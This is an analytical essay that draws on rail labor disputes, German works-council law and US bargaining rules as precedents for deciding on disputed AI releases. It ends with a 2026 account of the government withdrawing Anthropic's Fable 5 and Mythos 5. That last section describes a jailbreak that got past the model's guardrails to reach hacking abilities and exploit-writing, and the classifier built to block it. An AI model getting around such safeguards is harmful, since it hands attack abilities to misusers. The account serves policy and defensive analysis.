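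The disagreement over pay was narrow. In 2023 the MTA's largest union accepted raises of 3, 3 and 3.5 percent over three years, and five other unions at the railroad later took the same raises. Negotiators call such a settlement a pattern, and employers try to apply it to every later union so that none gains by holding out. The coalition accepted those three raises too, but it wanted a fourth year with a 6.5 percent raise to make up for inflation.

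The two sides did very little direct bargaining. The unions wanted to negotiate together, and the railroad wanted to meet them one at a time. Four of the unions applied for mediation in early 2024 without having held a single bargaining session, and the fifth applied after its members voted down a tentative agreement. Mediation sessions ran from March 2024 to July 2025, with a five-month gap. The mediators won one concession from the railroad, which was the offer of a fourth year. Gary Dellaverson, who negotiated for the railroad, testified that it made the offer only because the National Mediation Board (NMB) had strongly urged it to.

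In August 2025 the NMB proposed arbitration. The railroad accepted, the unions refused, and the NMB released both sides from mediation on August 18. The unions asked the President for an emergency board days before they could lawfully have struck, and asked for another in January 2026. Although the unions were the side seeking a change, they twice chose more delay, presumably because they expected a favorable report.

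### The first Long Island board

PEB 253 held four days of hearings and reported on October 17, 2025. It recommended a fourth-year raise of 4.5 percent, a $3,000 lump sum and full back pay. The three agreed raises compound to 9.8 percent, and the fourth brings the total to 14.74 percent. The board projected that prices in the New York region would rise 14.9 percent between June 2023 and July 2027. Workers would therefore end the contract with 99.86 percent of their starting buying power.

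The railroad argued that a fourth-year raise would break the pattern, and that these unions had never set it. The board replied that no pattern yet existed for the fourth year. It also noted that the MTA had not claimed to be unable to pay.

The board rejected nearly all of the railroad's proposals on work rules, the contract terms that govern who does which job and when extra pay is due. It found that the two sides had never seriously bargained over these proposals and that the railroad had offered little evidence for them. Kelli Coughlin, a labor relations officer at the railroad, testified that the unions had refused to discuss work rules to keep the subject away from the board.

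The board agreed that the unions had refused to engage, but it still counted the lack of bargaining against the proposals. This approach keeps surprises out of a hearing, but it rewards silence from the side that prefers the existing terms. Opponents of an AI release could likewise refuse to discuss the developer's proposed safeguards, then object that nobody had examined them.

Neither side accepted the report. At a public hearing in November 2025, the unions complained that 4.5 percent would at best match inflation, and the railroad complained that the board had abandoned the pattern. The two sides did not meet to bargain after the report. The railroad wanted to begin with work rules, and the unions would not meet until they had a written offer worth at least as much as the board's recommendations.

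The report thus gave the unions a minimum to hold out for, which made talks harder to start. Even so, the two sides moved closer. By February 2026 the unions had lowered their demand from 6.5 percent to 5 percent, and the railroad had added a fourth year to its formal offer.

### The second board's choice

Under the rules for commuter railroads, the next board had to choose one side's final offer as a whole. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 254* (2026) sets out both offers. The unions asked for 5 percent in the fourth year and no disputed changes to work rules. The railroad offered 3 percent, plus 1.5 percent in return for a list of changes.

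The railroad wanted to cut certain penalty payments, which date from the 1920s, from eight extra hours' pay to one. An engineer receives a payment for driving both a diesel and an electric train in one shift, or for combining passenger service with moving equipment in the yard. The unions' economist estimated that the cut would cost the average engineer $4,325, or about 4 percent of wages, and the railroad did not dispute the figure. The railroad also wanted to reorganize its ticket clerks' work and have more freedom to hire contractors. It had never put either proposal to the unions in that form before.

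On March 16, 2026, the board chose the unions' offer. It considered 5 percent "on the high side" but "not unreasonable," and it thought the work-rule changes made the railroad's offer worse regardless of the raises. It also noted that second boards have historically picked the offer closer to the first board's recommendation. If both sides know this, a first report has more influence than its advisory status suggests.

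The board saw promise in three of the railroad's smaller proposals, including computer-based training outside working hours and an 18-hour limit on continuous work. But it had to choose one side's offer in full, so it could not add these proposals to the unions' offer.

*Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR* (Lassen, 2026) reported the next day that the railroad had rejected the board's choice. A final sixty-day freeze was already in effect. In late April, the MTA's *LIRR Labor Update* (2026) still listed an offer of 3 percent and warned that a 5 percent raise would set a new pattern.

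### The strike and the settlement

The five unions struck at 12:01 a.m. on Saturday, May 16, 2026, and shut down a railroad that carries about 270,000 people a day. The state comptroller's office had estimated that a strike could cost the region $61 million a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Long Island Rail Road strike ends* (2026). The MTA provided free shuttle buses with room for about 13,000 rush-hour riders, but by Monday afternoon fewer than 2,200 people had used them.

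The unions used the boards' reports in a public campaign. IAM Union (2026) blamed the MTA's chairman, Janno Lieber, for ignoring two presidential boards. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for reelection, announced a settlement on Monday night, and trains began running again on Tuesday.

| Term | First board's recommendation | Unions' final offer, which the second board chose | Railroad's final offer | Settlement |
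|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three raises | 3%, 3%, 3.5% | 3%, 3%, 3.5% | 3%, 3%, 3.5% | 3%, 3%, 3.5% |
| Fourth-year raise | 4.5% | 5% | 3%, plus 1.5% tied to work-rule changes | 4.5% |
| Lump sum | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Contract length | 49 months | 49 months | 50.5 months | Six weeks longer |
| Training outside working hours | No | No | Up to 16 hours a year | Up to 16 hours a year |
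| Lower penalty pay and freer contracting | No | No | Yes | No |

The settlement combined the first board's raise with two modest items from the railroad's final offer. TCU/IAM's *Deal Reached on LIRR* (2026) called it "largely consistent" with PEB 253's recommendations. Lieber told Newsday that the concessions reduced the cost of the last raise by 0.7 of a percentage point. That is plausible, because the railroad had earlier valued the six-week extension at 0.4 of a point and the training at 0.25. Vesey's *MTA board approves LIRR unions' contract, formalizing agreement that ended strike* (2026) reported that the MTA put the net value of the fourth-year raise at about 3.8 percent. It also quoted a union leader who denied making any concessions.

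By the MTA's figures, the settlement was about 0.7 of a point better for the railroad than PEB 253's recommendation and about 1.2 points worse for the unions than the offer PEB 254 had chosen, but the railroad gave up the work-rule changes it most wanted. The strike may have affected only the concessions, since Newsday later reported, citing union and state sources, that the two sides had agreed on the raises before the deadline and settled the concessions on the strike's third day. A union insider claimed that the whole deal was available on May 15 and that Hochul had not approved it, but a state source disputed this in an interview with Newsday.

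The MTA was more worried about its other unions than about these five. The 0.7-point gain would save the railroad roughly $3.3 million a year on the five unions' pay, based on average cash pay of about $136,000 per member in 2025. That saving looks small beside the disruption. But Lieber had told PEB 253 that each extra percentage point would cost about $150 million across the authority, so the gain would save about $105 million if every union received the same deal. The president of the Transport Workers Union, which represents more than 40,000 subway and bus workers, said the Long Island contract would be the template for his own negotiations.

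Union members approved the contracts, by 97 percent at TCU/IAM and, according to Progressive Railroading, by 98 percent among the engineers. The MTA's board approved the contracts on June 24.

Frank Wilner, who wrote a book on the RLA, told Newsday that the procedure had worked as intended, citing the railroad's 32 years without a strike. That record is respectable, but we can't tell from it how many strikes there would have been under other rules. An MTA official hoped for a public debate about moving the railroad under New York's Taylor Law, which forbids strikes and sends deadlocked disputes to binding arbitration. In 1982 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that the Taylor Law should govern the railroad, so the change would probably need an act of Congress.

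### New Jersey Transit

New Jersey Transit's roughly 485 locomotive engineers belong to one of the unions that later struck on Long Island. Their contract became amendable in January 2020, and the railroad offered them the same terms as its other unions. The engineers wanted 15.36 percent on top of that because they earned at least $10 an hour less than engineers at three other railroads in the region. Neither side moved in more than twenty mediation sessions, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 252* (2025).

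The railroad, which this time preferred the existing arrangement, asked for both emergency boards. PEB 251 backed the pattern in August 2024 but recommended that the engineers also get a 6 percent raise in July 2027, partly to make up for inflation, and $3,000, mainly to compensate them for delay. The union had repeatedly asked for release from mediation, and the railroad had objected each time while refusing to change its position on the main issue.

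PEB 251 had recognized that mediation without a deadline can hurt the side seeking a change. PEB 252 disagreed about the compensation because it found that the engineers had kept more generous health benefits during the delay, worth roughly what they lost by waiting for their back pay.

Both sides rejected parts of PEB 251's report, but the report narrowed their dispute. Their final offers contained the same raises through 2026 and differed mainly over the July 2027 raise, for which the railroad offered 4 percent and the union asked for 14. In January 2025 PEB 252 chose the railroad's offer. The board found that the pay gap with other railroads had stayed about the same in percentage terms for decades, and that the union had not shown that the gap made engineers hard to recruit or keep.

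The board also wrote that 4 percent "seems too low" for a voluntary settlement, but that the right figure was much closer to 4 than to 14. It disapproved of two other parts of the railroad's offer but had no power to remove them.

The engineers struck anyway in May 2025 and settled within days. Later that year, managers at the Long Island Rail Road pointed to the New Jersey settlement as a way to resolve their own dispute, presumably because they preferred its terms to PEB 253's.

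The two sides' final offers were ten points apart, even though final-offer selection should push them toward the middle. Much of the gap probably arose because the board's choice was only advisory. An extreme offer is risky when the neutral's decision binds both sides, but the New Jersey union could lose before the board and still strike.

### What happened when a party refused

A board's terms became binding in only one of these disputes, when Congress imposed them on the freight unions. The financial penalties in the commuter rules did not stop the New Jersey engineers from striking or the Long Island Rail Road from refusing a board's terms.

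The difference in scale probably matters more than the penalties. A national freight strike would have reached every part of the country within days, and Congress had ended such disputes many times. The Long Island dispute mainly put pressure on the governor and the MTA, who could settle it themselves. Similarly, the advice of a board that examined an AI release would carry more weight if the developer expected a legislature or regulator to enforce it.

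In all three disputes, the boards also rejected the most ambitious demand for change. The freight unions didn't get paid sick leave, the Long Island Rail Road didn't get its new work rules, and the New Jersey engineers didn't close the pay gap. PEB 253 quoted an earlier board's view that recommendations should "mirror results that would be achieved" through good-faith bargaining. A board with that aim will look to existing contracts and comparable settlements, so a side that wants something new has to make an unusually strong case.

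## Disputes over new technology under compulsory procedures

The boards in the recent rail disputes were wary of big changes to existing contracts. In a much older dispute about whether diesel locomotives needed firemen, one board after another agreed with the railroads that most did not. Some firemen still held such jobs on diesels more than twenty years after the first of these findings. This dispute is the closest labor precedent for a contested AI deployment, because the two sides disagreed about which workers were still needed after a new machine was introduced.

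### Firemen on locomotives without fires

On a steam locomotive, the fireman shoveled coal and tended the fire. Diesels have no fire to tend, and Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* reports that the first ones to haul trains on main lines, in the early 1930s, ran with only an engineer in the cab. In 1935 the firemen's union threatened to strike one railroad, which then agreed to put a fireman on its streamlined passenger diesels. A national agreement in February 1937 required a fireman on mainline passenger diesels and on most others that put more than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels.

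The railroads gave up little at the time. The union expected about 700 extra jobs. The railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, according to figures they later gave to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels at all. By 1960 diesels had replaced steam, and about 30,000 jobs on freight trains and in rail yards were at stake. Anyone who writes rules for a use of AI while it is still rare could misjudge the eventual cost of those rules in the same way.

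On November 2, 1959, the railroads demanded the right to decide for themselves when to use firemen on freight and yard diesels. The demand did not cover passenger trains. The union argued that firemen made trains safer, kept engineers from being overworked and formed a pool of trained people who could become engineers.

### Four years of boards and delays

In October 1960 the two sides agreed to submit this and other disputes over work rules to a presidential commission, with five members each from the railroads, the unions and the public. After 96 days of hearings, the commission recommended in February 1962 that the railroads hire no more firemen for freight and yard work, keep those with at least ten years' service, and let the others go with notice and pay. The railroads accepted the report reluctantly, and the unions rejected it.

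The unions applied for mediation under the Railway Labor Act (RLA) only at that point. Mediation lasted about a month (National Mediation Board, 1963). The railroads were willing to arbitrate but the unions refused, and the National Mediation Board (NMB) ended mediation in July 1962. The unions then sued to stop the railroads from changing the rules. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that both sides were free to use self-help unless the President appointed an emergency board.

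President Kennedy appointed an emergency board in April 1963. It recommended that the railroads eliminate unnecessary firemen's jobs through negotiation and, if that failed, arbitration. If the union contested a cut, it would have to show that removing the fireman would unduly endanger or burden other employees. An AI board would also need a rule on who bears the burden of proof, and that rule could decide many cases in which the evidence is thin.

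That summer the Secretary of Labor offered to settle the remaining differences with a binding ruling, and Kennedy then proposed that Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg decide them. The railroads accepted both proposals, presumably because neutrals kept agreeing with them, but the unions rejected both. When the railroads prepared to act alone, however, they planned to impose their original 1959 demands instead of the commission's milder terms, according to the chronology by Emergency Board No. 177 (1970).

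Kennedy asked Congress to let the federal railroad regulator approve interim changes for two years. Congress chose arbitration instead, and Kennedy signed the law on August 28, 1963, as a national strike threatened.

### The 1963 arbitration law and award

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-108* (1963) was the first law to compel arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. It prohibited strikes and lockouts, and allowed changes to the disputed terms only by agreement or under the arbitrators' award. It also required the parties to undo any changes they had already made.

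The railroads and the unions each named two members of a seven-member board. Those four could not agree on the other three, so Kennedy named them. The law gave the board ninety days to decide two issues, the use of firemen and the size of the rest of the train crew. The board's award would be binding for no more than two years unless the parties agreed otherwise. The law sent the less important issues back to bargaining, and the parties settled those the following April with help from the White House.

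The board issued its award on November 26, 1963, the last day allowed. It rejected the common charge that firemen were paid to do nothing, but it noted that a brakeman usually also rode in the cab of a freight train and concluded that most freight and yard diesels did not need a fireman. The award let the railroads eliminate 90 percent of these jobs and let the union choose the 10 percent to keep in each district, on grounds of safety or workload. Both union members of the board dissented, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963).

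The award treated firemen differently according to their length of service.

| Length of service | Main terms of the award |
|---|---|
| Less than two years | Dismissal with severance pay |
| Two to ten years | Kept the job unless the railroad offered a comparable one, with five years' guaranteed earnings; refusing the offer meant dismissal with severance pay |
| More than ten years | Kept the job until death, retirement, resignation or dismissal for cause |

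Firemen who had worked only part-time or not at all in recent years had less protection. Over two years the railroads cut about 18,000 jobs, roughly 60 percent of those the award covered. They paid about $36 million in separation allowances, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Bangor and Aroostook R. Co. v. Brotherhood of Loc. F. & E.* (1966). About 1,200 firemen accepted other railroad jobs.

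### What happened when the award expired

The award ran out on March 31, 1966, after a short extension. The union argued that the old agreement was therefore back in force, and struck twelve railroads until a court ordered it to stop. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the award had created "a new status." The railroads did not have to restore the jobs they had cut, but they could not use the expired award to cut more. Later rulings kept that basic result. Either side could seek further changes only through the RLA's procedure.

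As a result, the status-quo obligation, which had protected the firemen's jobs before the award, now protected the railroads' cuts. In November 1965 the union asked for most of the jobs back, but the NMB did not release that dispute from mediation until November 1969. Temporary permission to deploy an AI system could have the same result. If users and businesses came to depend on the system before the permission expired, its opponents would become the side asking for a change, and any further delay would work against them.

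The two years of cuts also gave the parties new evidence to argue over. In 1970 the union presented statistics linking an increase in accidents to the loss of firemen, and the railroads presented evidence of little or no connection. Emergency Board No. 177 did not find the union's case strong enough to overturn the earlier findings. A trial period for an AI system could end the same way unless both sides agree beforehand on what to measure and what result would count as failure.

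Emergency Board No. 177 wrote that "Imposed recommendations or binding arbitration have failed to resolve the issue." The dispute did continue in court and in bargaining for years, but the arbitration award changed how railroads staffed their trains and saved them more than a billion dollars in six years.

In 1972 the parties agreed on a program to train firemen as engineers, without requiring a fireman on any particular freight or yard job. The dispute continued, and in 1985 the firemen's committees voted 46 to 43 against a national contract that would have sent the question to arbitration if further talks failed. Another emergency board then recommended phasing the job out as people left, 26 years after the railroads' original demand. About 5,000 of the jobs remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* (1985).

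Canada settled the same question much faster. Canadian Pacific proposed to stop using firemen on freight and yard diesels in early 1956. After a brief strike, a royal commission rejected each of the union's safety arguments and endorsed the company's plan to protect longer-serving firemen. The union struck again in May 1958, but the other rail unions gave it little support and it gave in after three days. The dispute took a little over two years. Canadian Pacific was a single company facing an isolated union, so the American procedure doesn't fully explain why the American dispute lasted longer. Still, the firemen's weakness became obvious once they struck, and the American procedure delayed a strike for years.

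The procedure delayed the railroads' savings on labor but not their switch from steam to diesel locomotives, which they finished while the rule on firemen was still in force. An equivalent AI rule would let a hospital start using a diagnostic system at once but require it to keep the same number of radiologists until the dispute was over.

### Germany's rules on AI at work

German law can delay the introduction of the technology itself. Employees can elect a works council, which negotiates with management under the Works Constitution Act. Section 74 forbids the works council and the employer to take industrial action against each other, according to the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation. Unions can still strike over wages, but a works council that objects to new software needs another way to break a deadlock.

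The works council's strongest right is in section 87(1) no. 6, which covers technical devices for monitoring employees' behavior or performance. Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for businesses, explains that this includes software and that the employer can act only if the works council agrees. German courts apply the provision to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht* (Buschmann and Klee, 2025) reports that a speaker at a labor law conference singled out the provision as the most likely basis for works council rights over AI.

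Under this rule, a system that scores call-center workers' conversations needs the works council's agreement, but one that keeps no information about who used it may not, however much it changes the work. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court applied this distinction to ChatGPT. A company had let its employees use the chatbot in a web browser through private accounts, and the works council asked the court to stop this. The court refused, largely because the company could not see activity in those accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. It also treated the company's guidelines on using AI as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may give without the council's agreement. The case might have gone differently if the company had supplied the accounts and could see the records.

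A 2021 reform added AI to three provisions of the Act. The law firm Freshfields points out that these provisions do not define the term. Under section 90, the employer must inform and consult the works council about planned uses of AI. Under section 95, the works council has its usual say over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals even when the employer uses AI to write them.

The third provision, section 80(3), makes it easier for a works council to get expert advice. A works council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert. When it has to assess AI, the law presumes the need and the employer pays, although the two sides must still agree on the details. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists this right alongside employers' duty under Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act to inform the works council before using a high-risk AI system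 at work. A right to information is much more useful to people who can pay someone to interpret it, and the same would be true of outsiders questioning a developer's safety tests.

### The conciliation committee

If the two sides cannot agree on a matter that requires the works council's consent, either can take it to a conciliation committee under section 76. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree, the labor court appoints one. If one side stays away, the chair and the members who attend can decide without it.

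The committee hears both sides and votes. The chair sits out the first vote, but if it is tied, the members resume discussion and the chair votes in the next round. Since the two sides have equal numbers, the chair's vote often settles the matter. The committee must give "due regard" to the interests of both the business and its employees. Its decision takes the place of an agreement, and either side has two weeks to ask the labor court to rule that the committee exceeded its powers.

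The works council can therefore stop a monitoring system from starting until there is an agreement or a committee decision, but it has no permanent veto, because the committee can approve the system over its objections. The Act requires the committee to act "without delay" but sets no fixed deadline. Either side can normally end the agreement resulting from the decision with three months' notice, but the terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Whoever wins the first decision therefore has the advantage of the status quo, as in the firemen's case.

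### Deutsche Telekom

Companies can negotiate rules for AI before any particular system causes a dispute. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes how the telephone company Deutsche Telekom did so. In the mid-2010s, its works council organized an eight-month study of new digital tools, and the council and the company then signed a series of agreements based on the findings.

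Management must now consult the works council before it buys new technology. The two sides assess the risk to workers and decide together whether to prohibit the tool or negotiate terms for it. Management also draws up a plan of the digital systems it expects to introduce, so the works council can raise objections early. One joint group reviews how the company analyzes employee data, and another checks AI tools against agreed ethical rules. Under a 2010 agreement, automation must first reduce subcontracted work, which gives the company's own employees some job security.

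The company still adopted AI under the agreements. Call-center workers could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looked up information, and most used it and helped correct its mistakes. In 2024 the company and its employees' representatives also agreed on an AI system that builds work schedules from the shifts employees choose. Managers reported better service and fewer repeat calls.

Equitable Growth's account is favorable, and one of its two authors works for an American telecommunications union. It covers a single large company with strong worker representation, so it can't show how often such agreements work. But it plausibly explains that management benefited because consulting before a purchase reduced the risk that the works council would object after the company had paid for an expensive system. A developer could likewise save money by hearing objections before it trains a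 model, because it has spent most of the model's cost by the time of release.

### Most private employers in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most American private employers outside railroads and airlines. It requires an employer to bargain with its employees' union over wages, hours and working conditions. If an employer lays people off because of AI, it almost certainly has to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay. Whether it must bargain before deciding to use the AI is unsettled.

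The Supreme Court has required employers to bargain over some business decisions but not others. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save money. The Court held that the manufacturer should have bargained over the decision because its basic operation had not changed. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business.

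An employer that uses AI to do the same work for less money resembles the manufacturer in *Fibreboard*, but one that uses AI to create a new product has a better claim to decide alone. Many employers will have both aims, and the union may have little evidence of which mattered more. By the start of 2026, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the law, had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. Unions had begun withdrawing unusual cases because they feared that President Trump's appointees would set precedents against them.

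Even where the duty applies, it only requires bargaining. An employer that negotiates in good faith and reaches a deadlock can generally introduce the technology on the terms it last offered. The labor board can later rule that an employer acted unlawfully, but no neutral board can delay the technology's introduction while it tries to settle the dispute.

### What union contracts require

American unions have tried to write limits on AI into their contracts. The clauses range from advance notice to a ban.

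| Union and employer | What the contract requires |
|---|---|
| Culinary Union and Las Vegas hotels and casinos, 2023 | Advance notice, training and severance pay; good-faith bargaining over decisions to introduce AI |
| United Auto Workers and Ford | Advance notice of new technology; a joint committee to study AI for worker safety |
| Writers Guild of America and studios, 2023 | Disclosure of AI-generated material; writers control whether they use AI |
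| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and studios | An actor's consent before making or using a digital replica, with rules on pay |
| Teamsters and UPS, 2023 | No technology that would eliminate a significant part of the workforce until 2028 |
| International Longshoremen's Association and port employers | No fully automated technology |

Notice gives workers time to prepare or bargain, but it doesn't let them refuse. An arbitrator made the same distinction in 1962, after telegraphers had struck the Chicago & North Western railroad for a month over job security. According to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*, the railroad had to discuss layoffs with the union but could make the final decision itself. In return, it would give ninety days' notice and pay dismissed telegraphers 60 percent of their annual earnings for up to five years.

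The actors' clause goes further by letting each actor refuse a replica. It works partly because the actors are easy to identify. A general-purpose AI model may affect millions of people, and a developer could not ask each of them for consent.

Equitable Growth notes that these contracts also protect few Americans, even in the industries that have them. A works council's rights come from a statute, so it doesn't have to win them again in each round of bargaining.

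### Who could start the procedure, what waited and who decided

The three systems gave the opponents of a new technology very different powers.

| | Diesel firemen | German AI systems that can monitor employees | US private employers without an AI clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could start the procedure | Either side could seek mediation; the President and Congress added boards | The employer or the works council | The union can demand bargaining, but there is no neutral procedure |
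| What had to wait | Job cuts, but not the locomotives | The AI system | At most, the change the union can bargain over |
| Who had the last word | Arbitrators, for two years | The conciliation committee, subject to limited court review | Usually the employer |

Germany's procedure is the most useful model for disputed AI deployments because it stops the system before it is used and then produces a decision. But it covers one employer's use of a tool in its own workplace, where both sides know the work and have to keep dealing with each other. A conciliation committee also weighs only the interests of the business and its employees. The 1963 law required its arbitrators to consider "adequate and safe transportation service to the public" as well, and three of the seven were public members.

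## Disputed AI releases in 2026

German law halts a disputed AI system in the workplace until a committee decides, but no American statute does the same. The federal government still held up two frontier models in June 2026. It forced Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to withdraw one that the public was already using. It also persuaded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to offer another only to a small group of customers at first. Officials and company engineers settled both cases in private.

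Both disputes were about hacking. The newest models could find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which is useful for defending computer systems and for attacking them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies sixty days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, would decide which models qualify. Within the same sixty days, the agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring such models to the government before release.

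A developer that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and the developer choose those partners together. The public may wait longer, since this release is limited to the partners. The order gives officials no power to postpone the release and does not specify what happens if they still object when the thirty days end.

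A May draft of the order had allowed ninety days, and some people in the industry wanted fourteen, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The White House postponed the signing for about two weeks amid concern about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The only two notable changes BGR found in this part of the order were the shorter period and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

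Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This prevents officials from citing the order as the legal basis for a licensing system, but it does not ban licensing, and another clause preserves any powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the thirty days.

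The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said a voluntary review could fail if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or thirty days was too short to find the risks.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

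Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. A formal procedure would at least have left a record of which account was right.

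On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon contacted administration officials after its researchers found a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

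Anthropic did not take the two models down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a license before allowing access to either model by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

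Lutnick apparently intended this result. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that evening after realizing that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The legal grounds

Export controls normally govern goods and technology that leave the country or pass to foreigners. Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the Commerce Department's regulations, allows the department to require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and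 Russia. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

Mayer Brown considered this use of the law new in several ways. The Commerce Department had previously tried to control the numerical weights inside AI models, but never a model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it. Lutnick had also used a rule about particular countries to restrict foreigners everywhere, including citizens of American allies. The firm accepted, however, that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services.

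The department often sends companies private letters like this, for example about selling chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

### What Amazon had found

Anthropic disputed the evidence the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

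Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It thought no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it had aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or very expensive to find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

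Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

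The administration's fullest public defense came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology who had earlier led its AI policy. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on June 13 that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He based this account on conversations with people inside and outside government.

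He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. In his view, any bypass that lets people operate such a weapon is serious. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the tasks in Amazon's report did not need a model as strong as Fable. They are weaker evidence about what else a determined attacker might have obtained from Fable with the same technique. Officials could reasonably worry about that, but they needed some evidence that the technique worked for more than the reported tasks. A US official said the government had run its own tests, without giving any results.

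Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report, and pointed out that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. On June 14, more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

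### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they met officials almost every day to show that the company had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, decided that Anthropic's first changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic made further changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them. Tom Brown, a cofounder with technical expertise, went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists.

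On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he wrote that these partners had appropriate safeguards in place and cited "significant progress" in the talks. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the selected organizations were all American, although the June 12 directive had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

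Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The main technical change was an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, and some users complained that Fable had become worse at coding and basic biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

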